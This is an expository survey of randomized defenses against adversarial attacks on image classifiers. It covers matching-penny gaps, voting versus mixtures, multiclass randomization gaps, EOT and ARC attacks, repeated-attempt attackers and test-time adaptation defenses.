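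A mixture beats the best single classifier only if its expected gap is larger than the difference between its members' average risk and that classifier's risk. If two classifiers have risks of 0.40 and 0.46 and the defender picks each half the time, their average risk is 0.43, so the expected gap must exceed 0.03.

The gap can take any value from 0 to 1. In one example from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, every input is at the origin with the same label, and the defender has one linear classifier for each direction. Each classifier errs at exactly one point within the attacker's reach, and that point differs between classifiers, so each has a risk of 1. If the defender picks the direction uniformly at random, any point the attacker chooses fools at most one of infinitely many classifiers, so the risk is 0 and the gap is 1. The gap is 0 when the classifiers' regions lie one inside the other,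 as with spam filters that apply different cut-offs to the same score. The rewrite with the lowest score gets past every filter that any rewrite could get past, so choosing the cut-off at random doesn't help.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also give an example with ordinary linear classifiers, in which the attacker can move a point in the plane by up to 1. Half of the inputs are at (0, 1) with the label +1. The other half have the label −1 and are split equally among (−2.7, 1.1), (2.7, 1.1) and (0, −2). A linear classifier that withstands attacks on the first point can withstand attacks on only one of the other three, and failing on the first point costs at least 1/2, so the best possible risk for a linear classifier is 1/3. Two mirror-image classifiers achieve it. With coordinates (u, v), g₁ answers +1 when

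$$0.825\,u+0.565\,v+0.537>0$$

and g₂ uses the same rule with −0.825. Both are safe at (0, 1) and fail at (0, −2). In addition, g₁ fails at the point on the right and g₂ at the point on the left.

The attacker can move the point (0, −2) up and to the right to fool g₁, or up and to the left to fool g₂. Adding the conditions for fooling each classifier shows that a point that fools both must have v of at least −0.95, but the attacker can raise v only to −1. Choosing between g₁ and g₂ with a fair coin therefore fails half the time on each of the three points labelled −1, for a risk of 1/4, which is lower than that of any linear classifier.

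### A vote in place of a coin

A defender who has g₁ and g₂ can also combine them without randomizing. One rule outputs +1 if either classifier does, and another outputs +1 only if both do. The table gives the probability that the best attack succeeds on each point.

| Point (label, share of inputs) | g₁ | g₂ | Fair coin | +1 if either says so | +1 if both say so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) (+1, 1/2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
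| (−2.7, 1.1) (−1, 1/6) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| (2.7, 1.1) (−1, 1/6) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, −2) (−1, 1/6) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial risk | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

The rule that requires agreement never fails, because no attack on a point labelled −1 fools both classifiers at once. Its boundary is a wedge, which no single linear classifier can produce.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that some rule of this kind always matches or beats the coin when there are two labels. Let h(x) be the probability that a randomized classifier answers +1 on x. For a threshold α between 0 and 1, let h^α be the deterministic classifier that answers +1 when h(x) > α. For any mixture of finitely many classifiers,

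$$R^{\varepsilon}_{adv}(h)=\int_0^1 R^{\varepsilon}_{adv}(h^\alpha)\,d\alpha\;\ge\;\min_\alpha R^{\varepsilon}_{adv}(h^\alpha)$$

The matching penny gap explains why. Suppose the defender draws α uniformly and answers with h^α. The probability that α falls below h(x) is h(x), so the defender gives each answer with the same probability as the original mixture. The regions where the classifiers h^α answer +1 are nested, so their gap is zero and the mixture's risk is the average of their risks. At least one h^α therefore has a risk no higher than the mixture's.

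For the fair coin between g₁ and g₂, any threshold below 1/2 gives the "either" rule and any higher one gives the "both" rule, and the average of 1/2 and 0 is the coin's risk of 1/4. In the three-point example, the "either" rule for f₁ and f₂ has a risk of 1. The two classifiers never both answer +1, so the "both" rule always answers −1 and has a risk of 1/2. The average is again the coin's risk, 3/4. (Always answering +1 would also have a risk of 1/2, since the labels are equally common.)

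With M equally likely classifiers, the thresholds give M voting rules, from "at least one outputs +1" to "all output +1". The theorem also covers defenses that add random noise to the input before classifying it. Their deterministic counterpart is randomized smoothing, which returns the label the classifier most often assigns to noisy copies of the input. For any noise defense with two labels, there is a smoothing classifier that is at least as robust, although it may need a threshold other than one half.

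A vote runs every classifier on each input, while a mixture runs only one. The two-filter game allows only one filter at a time, so the filters can't vote. When that limit applies in practice, as it may for human reviewers or models that need a lot of compute, the theorem is not a reason to stop randomizing.

The proof also assumes that the attacker can move without penalty. Suppose a mixture never errs on some input as it stands but errs with probability 0.3 at the worst point within reach, and that moving subtracts 0.1 from the attacker's gain. The attacker's net gain is then 0.2. If the defender instead drew a threshold and the attacker saw it, the attacker would move only in the 30 percent of cases where the move succeeds and would gain 0.9 each time, an average of 0.27. The deterministic classifiers given by these thresholds are therefore worse on average than the mixture, so the mixture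 may beat all of them, as it must for Pinot and colleagues' theorem to hold.

Every error must also cause the same loss. In Roussillon and Loiseau's example, a bank flags payments of 1,000 euros with probability 75 percent, which caps the fraudster's expected gain at 100 euros. Without randomizing, the bank could get the same cap by flagging every payment over 100 euros, but it would then stop all honest payments of 1,000 euros instead of three quarters of them. Randomizing helps here because missing a fraudulent payment of 1,000 euros costs the bank ten times as much as missing one of 100.

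### Families that gain nothing from mixing

Whether a defender gains by mixing classifiers from a family depends on whether the family already contains the votes among its members. The region where a vote gives +1 is a union of intersections of the voting classifiers' +1 regions. For example, the region for "at least two of three" is the union of the three pairwise overlaps. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude that if a family of two-label classifiers is closed under union and intersection, meaning that the union and intersection of any two members' +1 regions are also +1 regions of members, then no mixture of finitely many members has a lower risk than the family's deterministic classifiers can reach.

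The family of all classifiers meets this condition, and so does the family of cut-offs on a single score. The pair f₁ and f₂ does not, and neither do linear classifiers in the plane, because the overlap of two half-planes can be a wedge. Neural networks of a fixed size usually don't either, since a network that computes the "both" rule for two others must contain both of them. A mixture of small networks can therefore beat every individual network of the same size and still lose to a larger one, so when an experiment finds a gain from randomizing, the size of the deterministic network used for comparison matters.

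### The lowest risk with two labels

The threshold theorem doesn't say how low the risk can go. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, answered this for two labels with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. If the two labels are equally common and p₀ and p₁ are the distributions of their inputs, the lowest adversarial risk of any classifier is

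$$R^*=\tfrac12\big[1-D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)\big]$$

D_ε is the smallest possible share of pairs more than 2ε apart when every input of one label is paired with an input of the other. The attacker can move both inputs in a closer pair to their midpoint, where any classifier gets one of the two wrong.

In the three-point example, every input at 0 is within 1 of its partner at −1 or +1. That is less than 2ε, which is 2, so D_ε is 0 and the lowest risk is 1/2. Always giving the same answer achieves it. For the two bell curves of the previous section, centred on −2 and +2 with an attack budget of 1, D_ε is 0.683 and the lowest risk is 15.9 percent, which a boundary at 0 achieves.

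The 2022 paper extended the formula to labels that are not equally common and proved that the pure equilibrium exists. The attacker's strategy is a pair of altered distributions, one for each label, in which no input has moved further than ε. Such a distribution may move some inputs at the same point left and others right, which the previous section counted as randomizing. The equilibrium is pure mainly in the sense that the defender uses a single classifier. As in the bell-curve example, it can also rely on moves that gain the attacker nothing, which is why Pinot and colleagues found no such equilibrium once each move carried a penalty.

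### Three labels

With two labels, a single number describes a randomized answer, and thresholding that number gives an ordered family of deterministic classifiers. With three labels there is no such order, and the theorem fails. The simplest counterexample places three equally common inputs with different labels at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1. If the attacker's budget is 0.55, it can move any two inputs to a common point but cannot bring all three together. A deterministic classifier must pick one label at the midpoint of each side, which leaves at least one end of that side open to attack. At most one corner is therefore safe, so the classifier's risk is at least 2/3. A classifier that answers with each of the two nearest labels half the time has a risk of 1/2 at every corner.

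Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that this randomized classifier is a mixture of six deterministic ones. Each ranks the three labels in a different order and answers with the highest-ranked label whose corner is within reach of the point. At any corner, the attacker can fool four of the six by choosing a separate move for each, but no single move fools more than three. The gap is therefore 4/6 − 3/6 = 1/6. Subtracting it from the six classifiers' average error under attack gives the mixture's error, 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/2.

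A larger budget removes the advantage of randomizing. Once the budget reaches 0.577, the attacker can move all three inputs to the centre of the triangle, where any classifier gives the three labels an average probability of at most 1/3. The best risk is then 2/3 with or without randomizing.

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, generalised this reasoning to any finite set of inputs. They record the possible collisions in a conflict hypergraph, whose points are the labelled inputs. A hyperedge is an edge that can join any number of points, not just two. A set of inputs forms a hyperedge if their labels are all different and the attacker can move them all to one location.

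Let qᵢ be the probability that a classifier labels input i correctly under the worst attack. At a common location the probabilities of the different labels add up to at most 1, so the values of q in each hyperedge also add up to at most 1. Dai and colleagues prove that these are the only restrictions. If pᵢ is the share of input i, the best accuracy under attack is therefore

$$\max_q\ \sum_i p_i\,q_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in e}q_i\le 1\ \text{for every hyperedge}\ e$$

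For a randomized classifier, each qᵢ can be any number between 0 and 1, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. A deterministic classifier either withstands the attack on an input or fails, so each qᵢ must be 0 or 1. The problem is then set packing, which means finding the heaviest collection of points with no two in the same hyperedge. Set packing is NP-hard, so the best deterministic classifier for a given set of inputs is harder to find than the best randomized one. The randomized version is called fractional set packing.

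### The pentagon and larger gains

Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, use the two packing problems to calculate the randomization gap, which is the lowest deterministic risk minus the lowest randomized risk. In one example, five equally common inputs, each with a different label, form a pentagon, and the attacker can bring two inputs together only if they are neighbours. A deterministic classifier can protect two inputs that are not neighbours, but any third would be next to one of them, so its best accuracy is 2/5 and its lowest risk is 3/5.

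A randomized classifier can set every q to 1/2, for a risk of 1/2. It cannot do better, because adding up the limits for the five neighbouring pairs counts each q twice and gives

$$2(q_1+q_2+q_3+q_4+q_5)\le 5$$

The average of the five values is therefore at most 1/2. The attacker can keep any classifier's accuracy to at most 1/2 by sending each input to one of its two meeting points with equal probability, which makes both labels equally common at each point. The randomization gap is 3/5 − 1/2 = 1/10.

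The table compares several arrangements of equally common inputs in which every input has a different label. When four inputs form a square, the deterministic classifier protects two opposite corners and has a risk of 1/2, and randomizing does not lower that risk.

| Arrangement | Lowest deterministic risk | Lowest randomized risk | Randomization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three inputs, any two can meet | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
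| Three inputs, all three can meet | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Four in a ring, neighbours can meet | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Five in a ring, neighbours can meet | 3/5 | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| K inputs, any two can meet but no three | 1 − 1/K | 1/2 | 1/2 − 1/K |

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that a set of inputs allows a positive gap, for some choice of input frequencies, only if the conflicts contain at least one of two structures. One is a group of inputs in which every pair can meet but the whole group cannot, as in the triangle. The other is a ring of five or more inputs, odd in number, in which either only neighbours can meet or every pair except neighbours can meet. Neither structure can occur with only two labels. Conflicts join only inputs with different labels, so two labels must alternate around any ring of conflicts, which makes its length even.

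These structures are necessary for randomizing to help, but not sufficient. In the triangle, for example, randomizing stops helping once at least half of the inputs have the same label, because always answering with that label is then just as good. A computer can check for the structures quickly, but deciding whether a distribution's gap reaches a given size is co-NP-complete, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist.

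The structures also depend on how the model measures distance. If the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε, as in most of the image experiments, the points it can reach from each picture form a box. If every two of these boxes overlap, they all share a point, so the triangle can't occur, but odd rings still can.

The last row of the table shows that the gap can come as close to 1/2 as one likes, and with ten labels it is already 0.4. One way to build this case is to put each input one unit along its own axis in a K-dimensional space and set the budget to 1/√2, so that the attacker can bring any two together at their midpoint but never three. For other distance measures, including the pixel-by-pixel budget, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues adapt a method from graph theory that enlarges a graph in rounds. After t rounds the gap is at least

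$$\tfrac12-\big(\tfrac23\big)^t\,n_0$$

where n₀ is the number of points at the start. Each round makes the graph six times as large. Starting from a pentagon, the formula guarantees a positive gap only after six rounds, when there are 233,280 points. The theorem shows that large gaps exist under any such budget, but not that they are common.

Meetings of three or more classes seem to matter little in image data. Dai and colleagues calculated the lowest possible risk on the training pictures of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the attacker's budget measured as straight-line distance between pictures. In problems with three classes, allowing for three-way meetings changed the result only once the risk was above 0.4. With all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and a budget of 3, including about 3 million three-way and 10 million four-way meetings left the computed lower limit unchanged. At the small budgets used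 in practice, this limit nearly matched an upper limit for deterministic classifiers, so Dai and colleagues expected little difference between deterministic and randomized classifiers.

The lowest possible risk on the CIFAR-10 training pictures was zero when the attacker could move each picture a straight-line distance of up to 2. The standard budget, which lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8/255, moves a picture by at most 1.74, so the attacker cannot turn two training pictures of different classes into the same picture. Some deterministic classifier therefore labels all of them correctly under attack, and randomizing cannot improve on it. Trained networks are far from that limit. On three CIFAR-10 classes, at a budget where the lowest possible risk was near zero, Dai and colleagues could not train a network to a risk much below 0.6, while guessing gives 0.67. The limit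 applies only to the training pictures, and a classifier that reached it by memorising them might do badly on new ones. Even so, the main difficulty is finding a good classifier, and randomizing could help with that only by making up for the weaknesses of imperfect networks.

### Fixing the draws in advance

The threshold theorem shows that a good deterministic rule exists for two labels, but a defender may want a direct way to make a randomized classifier deterministic. For example, a bank that refuses a payment may want to give the same answer if it sees the same case again. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, draw the random numbers R₁ to R_t once, before the classifier is used. For every input, they run the classifier with each of the t draws and give the majority answer.

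Fixing a single draw fails, as it did in the two-filter game. With many draws, an attacker who knows all of them still has to find one altered input that fools most of the t versions. Suppose that on some input, no attack fools the randomized classifier with probability more than 1/2 − η. For any particular altered version, the majority of many draws is then very likely to be right. If t is large enough, this holds for all the altered versions at once. Writing |A| for the number of altered versions open to the attacker and δ for a small tolerance, Ahmadi and colleagues prove that

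$$t=\frac{100}{\eta^2}\,\log\frac{|A|}{\delta}$$

draws are enough. If r is the adversarial risk of the randomized classifier, then with probability at least 1 − δ the vote has a risk of at most

$$\delta+\frac{2r}{1-2\eta}$$

For a randomized classifier with a risk of 10 percent, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 26 percent. The factor of 2 arises because the vote may always fail on an input where the randomized classifier fails only half the time. In the pentagon, r is 1/2, so the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing, as it must if no deterministic classifier can match the randomized one.

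The number of draws is also impractical for pictures. A budget of 8 out of 255 allows up to 17 values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, so |A| can be as large as 17³⁰⁷². With the same η and δ, the formula gives about 87 million draws.

Ahmadi and colleagues' experiment used far fewer draws. They started from a defense by Dong and Xu (2023) that replaces part of a network's first layer with random filters and draws new ones for each picture. Instead, they drew 11 sets of filters in advance, trained a separate network for each set and took a majority vote of the 11 networks. They compared this with the original defense, using a majority vote over 30 fresh draws for each picture. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 out of 255.

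| Test | 11 networks with fixed filters | One network, 30 fresh draws |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched pictures | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| One-step attack | 66.0% | 64.5% |
| 20-step PGD | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| AutoAttack | 67.0% | 65.9% |

The fixed filters did slightly better on every test, but the defender had to train 11 networks instead of one, and voting among separately trained networks could alone explain the gain. Both methods' scores under attack are also doubtful. AutoAttack is normally a harder test than PGD, yet both defenses scored higher against it. This suggests that the attacks were poorly matched to defenses that vote, and that an adaptive attack, one designed against the particular defense, would lower the scores.

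## Randomized image classifiers under attack: the experiments

By 2018, several research groups had tried to protect image classifiers by adding a random step. One randomly resized each picture and padded it with a random border. Another averaged the network's answers over 30 random crops of the picture, and a third switched off some of the network's internal signals at random. The ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference accepted all three papers, which reported that the defenses withstood white-box attackers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then attacked each defense within the limits its designers had set and reduced its accuracy to 0 percent, as they reported in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

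### Attacking the average

A random step in the defense changes the gradient that PGD follows each time the attacker computes it. Suppose that, for one pixel, the gradient points up in 60 percent of draws and down in the other 40 percent. An attacker who uses one draw per step moves the pixel the wrong way 40 percent of the time and may make no progress. But the average gradient points up, and an attacker who averages 100 draws gets the wrong direction less than 3 percent of the time.

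Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses this average. Let f be the network and t a random change to the picture, such as a crop. At each step, the attacker draws m changes t₁ to t_m and computes

$$g=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\nabla_x L\big(f(t_j(x)),y\big)$$

The attacker then moves the picture in the direction of g, as in ordinary PGD. This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. EOT therefore searches for the point that does the most damage on average over the draws, and the supremum in the adversarial risk of a randomized classifier is the supremum of this same average.

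Some defenses also include a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding colours to a few levels. Athalye and colleagues run this step normally when computing the network's output, but replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The approximation can be as simple as treating the step as if it left the picture unchanged.

They also listed signs that a defense is only disrupting the attack, such as a one-step attack doing better than a many-step one, an attack without access to the network doing better than one with access, or accuracy staying above zero when the attack has an unlimited budget. According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), research on randomized defenses has since been required to include checks of this kind.

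### What random preprocessing still buys

Random preprocessing makes the attacker work harder. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* tested the random-crop defense and two others that add random noise to every pixel. One of these, Randomized Squeezing, rounds the colours after adding the noise. The attacks, built from EOT and the gradient substitute for rounding, defeated all three defenses on 100 photographs. Against versions without randomness, the attack needed fewer than 20 steps to raise the probability of the attacker's chosen label to 0.8. Against Randomized Squeezing, it needed about 45 steps to reach 0.6 with moderate noise and 140 with twice as much. It also had to alter the photographs more. The paper suggests that this added difficulty could be enough protection when the attacker has little time or can change the picture only slightly.

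The same defense did much better against attackers who knew the network but not the defense. On CIFAR-10 pictures with colours rounded to 5 bits, adding noise raised average accuracy over 11 such attacks from 20.6 to 49.2 percent. The noise also lowered accuracy on pictures that had not been attacked from 94.6 to 85.0 percent.

Noise can also come with a proof, so that the result no longer depends on which attacks someone has tried. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* considers a classifier that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each input and then applies a fixed network. If the attacker can move the input a straight-line distance of at most ε, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then

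$$R^{\varepsilon}_{adv}\;\le\;R+2\,\Phi\!\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\Big)-1$$

where R is the classifier's risk on untouched inputs. The noisy versions of two nearby pictures form two overlapping clouds, and no network can treat them more differently than the clouds themselves differ. With ε and σ both at 0.5, the attacker can add at most 0.38 to the risk. More noise tightens the bound but makes the pictures harder to recognise. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports over 82 percent accuracy on untouched pictures and a guaranteed 45 percent at a budget of 0.5. The budget is a straight-line distance, so this figure isn't comparable with scores for a budget of 8/255 per pixel.

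### A mixture that scored 55 percent

The 2018 defenses randomized the picture or the inside of one network. Pinot and colleagues had proved that a mixture of classifiers can improve on a deterministic one, so they tested a mixture of two networks. They trained the first adversarially, attacked it, and trained the second in the ordinary way on the resulting adversarial examples, so that it would be right where the first was wrong. For each picture, the defender used the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2.

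They followed the logic of EOT. With only two networks, they could compute the average over them exactly instead of estimating it from samples, and they ran PGD against that average for 100 steps. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the mixture scored 55 percent and the hardened network alone 42 percent. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the scores were 40 and 26 percent. The mixture lost 2 to 3 points on untouched pictures.

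### Why the attack missed

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that PGD on the average loss can fail against a mixture even when the attacker computes the average exactly. This can happen with only two linear classifiers. Suppose a fair coin chooses between them, both classify some point in the plane correctly, and the attacker can move the point by up to 1. The first classifier errs on everything at least 0.9 to the right of the point, and the second on everything at least 0.9 above it. Moving right by 1 fools the first classifier and moving up by 1 fools the second, so each attack works half the time.

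The gradient of the average loss points diagonally between the two, so PGD moves the point 0.71 to the right and 0.71 up, where both classifiers are still correct. Restarting from other points does not help, because the diagonal position has the highest average loss. If each classifier's score is the distance to its boundary, the average cross-entropy is 0.60 there and 0.54 at either of the successful attacks. Robey and colleagues found the same mismatch between cross-entropy and errors in adversarial training.

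Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for linear classifiers, PGD on the average loss is the same as PGD on an auxiliary classifier that may not be in the mixture. Their own attack, ARC, instead goes through the mixture's members one by one, starting with the one the defender uses most. For each member, it finds the shortest direction to that member's decision boundary and moves the current alteration far enough that way to fool the member, if the budget allows. It then shrinks the result to fit the budget and keeps it if the mixture's expected accuracy doesn't rise. For neural networks, ARC treats each network as linear near the current picture and repeats the procedure in small steps.

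For linear classifiers that all label the input correctly, ARC is guaranteed to find a successful attack if one exists, but not necessarily the best one. If the two boundaries in the example were 0.7 away instead of 0.9, the diagonal move would fool both classifiers, but ARC would stop with an attack that fools only one. Scores under ARC are therefore upper limits too.

The next table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at an attack budget of 8/255. Dbouk and Shanbhag built the mixtures using the method of Pinot and colleagues and chose the odds that did best against PGD. Those odds selected the hardened network about 90 percent of the time.

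| Network design | Hardened network alone, PGD | Mixture of two, PGD on the average loss | Mixture of two, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
| VGG-16 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 42.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |

Under ARC, every mixture scored lower than the hardened network it contained, and the same was true on three other image datasets, including ImageNet. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the mixtures, because the single networks in the table faced only PGD. In a later paper by the same researchers, a single ResNet-20 scored 42.0 percent under a version of ARC, so the mixtures' true deficit may be smaller than the one in the table. But when the researchers varied the odds of using each network, accuracy under ARC was always highest when the defender used the hardened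 network every time.

Giving PGD more starting points made it a slightly weaker attack. The ResNet-20 mixture's score rose from 61.1 percent to 62.8 percent with a random start and 63.0 percent with ten restarts. This fits the example, where the point with the highest average loss fools none of the classifiers.

PGD on the average loss overestimated robustness even more when the networks were trained to have different weaknesses. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three ResNet-20 networks trained by a method called DVERGE, each of which withstood about 87 percent of the attacks made against the others but none of those made against itself. A mixture that chose among them with equal odds scored 43.4 percent under PGD on the average loss and 14.9 percent under ARC. Xie and colleagues also used gradient attacks adapted to mixtures when they measured a small gain for FRAT, so that gain may be too high for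 the same reason.

### When mixing two networks can help

The follow-up by Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, derives what a mixture can achieve from the risks of its members. With two networks, each picture falls into one of five groups. The attacker can fool both networks with one alteration, or fool either one but never both at once, or fool only network 1, or only network 2, or neither. Write b, s, u₁ and u₂ for the shares of the first four groups. If the defender uses network 1 with probability α, the adversarial risk is

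$$b+s\,\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+u_1\,\alpha+u_2\,(1-\alpha)$$

As a function of α, this is two straight lines that meet at α = 1/2, so it is lowest at 0, 1/2 or 1. The defender should therefore flip a fair coin or use only one network. With individual risks η₁ and η₂, the fair coin gives

$$\tfrac12\big(\eta_1+\eta_2-s\big)$$

and beats the better network exactly when s is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂. (The matching penny gap of the previous section, averaged over all pictures, is s/2.) Odds of 90 to 10 can never be the only best choice. Pinot and colleagues' theorem does call for uneven odds, but it assumes an attacker who pays for every move, and the PGD attacker in their experiment paid nothing.

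The same reasoning shows that their 55 percent could not have been right. Dbouk and Shanbhag say that an attacker can fool the helper network on every picture. On the 42 percent of pictures where the hardened network withstood PGD, fooling the helper leaves the mixture right 80 percent of the time. On the other 58 percent, the attacker can fool the hardened network, which leaves the mixture right at most 20 percent of the time. The mixture's accuracy is therefore at most 0.42 × 0.8 + 0.58 × 0.2, or 45.2 percent.

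For M networks with risks η₁ ≤ … ≤ η_M, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that every mixture satisfies

$$\min_k\frac{\eta_k}{k}\;\le\;R^{\varepsilon}_{adv}\;\le\;\eta_M$$

The upper limit means that a mixture is never worse than its worst member. An ensemble that averages its members' scores has no such guarantee. Suppose that, on every picture, the attacker can fool exactly one of three networks, which one varies from picture to picture, and the fooled network becomes extremely confident. Each network has a risk of 1/3, and so does an equal mixture, but the average of the scores can be wrong on every picture. (A majority vote would always be right.)

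A mixture reaches the lower limit only if its networks' weaknesses hardly overlap. A mixture of five networks, each with a risk of 0.55, could in principle have a risk of 0.11. Dbouk and Shanbhag concede that real mixtures stay far above this limit, because an alteration that fools one network usually fools others.

They used these results to design a training method called BARRE, which starts with one adversarially trained network. Each further network begins as a copy of the one before it and trains on attacks against the whole mixture, including itself, so that it doesn't become an easy target as the helper had. During training, the method recalculates the best probabilities for choosing each network, using a rule much like Meunier and colleagues' algorithm, which lowers the probability of networks that do badly. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under a version of ARC with a budget of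 8/255.

| Network design | Networks in the mixture | One network | Mixture of separately trained networks | BARRE mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 5 | 42.0% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| MobileNetV1 | 5 | 46.2% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 48.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |

BARRE gained 3.4 to 5.4 points over a single network, and unlike the gain from 2020, this one held up under an attack designed for mixtures. But the same researchers designed both the defense and the attack, and the attack's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Most of the gain came from having several hardened networks, since separately trained networks scored only 0.3 to 1.6 points lower than BARRE.

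Randomness also did not make the networks more accurate than a deterministic combination. With four networks of each design, an ensemble that averages its members' scores had accuracy within 0.1 points of BARRE's. The mixture's advantage is that it runs one network per picture instead of four, which suits a device that can store several networks but lacks the computing power to run them all.

### Attackers who try again

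All the scores above give the attacker one attempt per picture. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out that a randomized classifier gives the attacker a new chance each time. If an altered input succeeds with probability p on one attempt, and the defender makes a fresh random choice every time, the probability of at least one success in N attempts is

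$$1-(1-p)^N$$

In the mixtures with 90 to 10 odds, the attacker could always fool the helper network, which the defender used a tenth of the time. Each attempt therefore succeeds with probability p = 0.1 even on a picture that the hardened network protects completely. An attacker who repeats the same input gets through with probability 0.41 within 5 attempts, 0.65 within 10 and 0.88 within 20, and needs to know only whether each attempt worked. Repeating an input doesn't help against a deterministic classifier, because it gives the same answer every time.

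Lucas and colleagues call this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. They measured it on randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies from the previous section, by comparing the usual version with one that reuses the same noise for every picture. On a single attempt, the two versions are equally accurate on average. Over repeated attempts, the fixed version's accuracy stayed the same, while the randomized version's fell, even with the 100 copies per answer that its designers had recommended.

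Lucas and colleagues attacked three defenses with PGD, and fixing the noise barely reduced robustness in two of them. Smoothing with fixed noise was as robust as the original from about 5 copies per answer, and the results were nearly identical for a defense that adds noise and then cleans the picture with a model of what pictures normally look like. The third, DiffPure, uses an image-generating diffusion model to remove the noise. Its accuracy fell from 88 to 67 percent when the noise never changed, but alternating between two noise patterns gave 83 percent and three patterns restored it to 88. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the cleaning. The 21-point difference could mean either that changing noise protects the pictures or that it makes PGD less effective.

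Their argument assumes that the attacker sends the same input repeatedly. An attacker who changes the input after each failure can learn how a fixed classifier behaves, as the spammer did in the two-filter game when the defender flipped the coin only once. Fixed noise is therefore better against an attacker who needs one success and only repeats the same input, while fresh noise can be better against one who learns from the answers and wants many successes. A defender could try to get both advantages by computing the noise from the input, so that the same input always gets the same answer, but the attacker could then get a fresh draw by changing a single pixel.

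The usual measure of an attack's success does not account for repeated attempts. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* defines a formal game in which the attacker submits N altered pictures and the score is the share that succeed. The attacker may submit only one altered version of each original picture, because otherwise they could raise the score by submitting slight variants of one successful picture. If each submission succeeds with probability 0.1, the expected score is 10 percent whatever N is, but an attacker who needs only one success has an 88 percent chance of getting it in 20 submissions.

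Giving the attacker even a second attempt can cancel the theoretical advantage of randomizing. In the pentagon example, the best randomized classifier has a risk of 1/2 on every input, while the best deterministic one has an overall risk of 3/5. If the attacker may try twice, the randomized classifier's risk rises to 3/4 and the deterministic one's stays at 3/5.

The guarantee that a mixture is no worse than its worst member does not hold if the attacker has unlimited attempts. The attacker can prepare an alteration that fools whichever network is vulnerable on a given picture and send it until the defender draws that network. The mixture therefore fails on every picture where at least one member can be fooled, so it is at least as bad as its worst member. This also applies to BARRE's mixtures, and adding networks to them can increase the number of such pictures but never reduce it.

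## Defenses that change themselves at test time

An adversarially trained network stays the same after training, while attackers keep looking for inputs that fool it. In *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021) proposed adjusting the network after the inputs arrive. They argued that this gives the defender a "last move advantage", since each adjustment comes after the attack.

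Their defense, dent, adjusts the network to lower the entropy of its answers, −Σ p_c log p_c, where p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. Entropy is high when the probabilities are close to equal. With two classes, it is 0.67 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1. An attack pushes an input towards the boundary between two classes, and lowering the entropy moves the answer away from that boundary.

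When a batch of pictures arrives, dent takes a few gradient steps on a small part of the network, the scales and offsets in the layers that normalize its internal signals. It then labels the batch and resets the network before the next one. A variant, dent+, adjusts the network separately for each picture.

Wang and colleagues added dent+ to adversarially trained networks and attacked them with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, using a budget of 8/255. Accuracy under attack rose from 59.5 to 82.3 percent for Carmon and colleagues' network, from 43.2 to 71.8 percent for Wong and colleagues', and from 41.4 to 64.4 percent for Ding and colleagues'. Mixtures of networks had raised accuracy under attack by only a few points.

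### One fixed function

Write f(x; θ) for the network's answer with weights θ, and Δ(x) for the adjustment that the defense makes when it receives x. The defended classifier's answer is

$$g(x)=f\big(x;\ \theta+\Delta(x)\big)$$

The defender computes Δ after the attacker chooses the input, but it fixes θ and the rule for computing Δ before any input arrives, so g is one fixed function of x. An attacker who knows the rule can compute g(x′) for any altered input x′ and look for one that g misclassifies. The defense's adversarial risk is the usual formula with g in place of f.

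Wang and colleagues pointed out that the attacker's gradient is "stale", because dent changes the network after the attacker has computed the gradient. This defeats an attack program that treats the network as fixed. An attacker can instead follow the gradient of g, or use a method that needs only g's labels.

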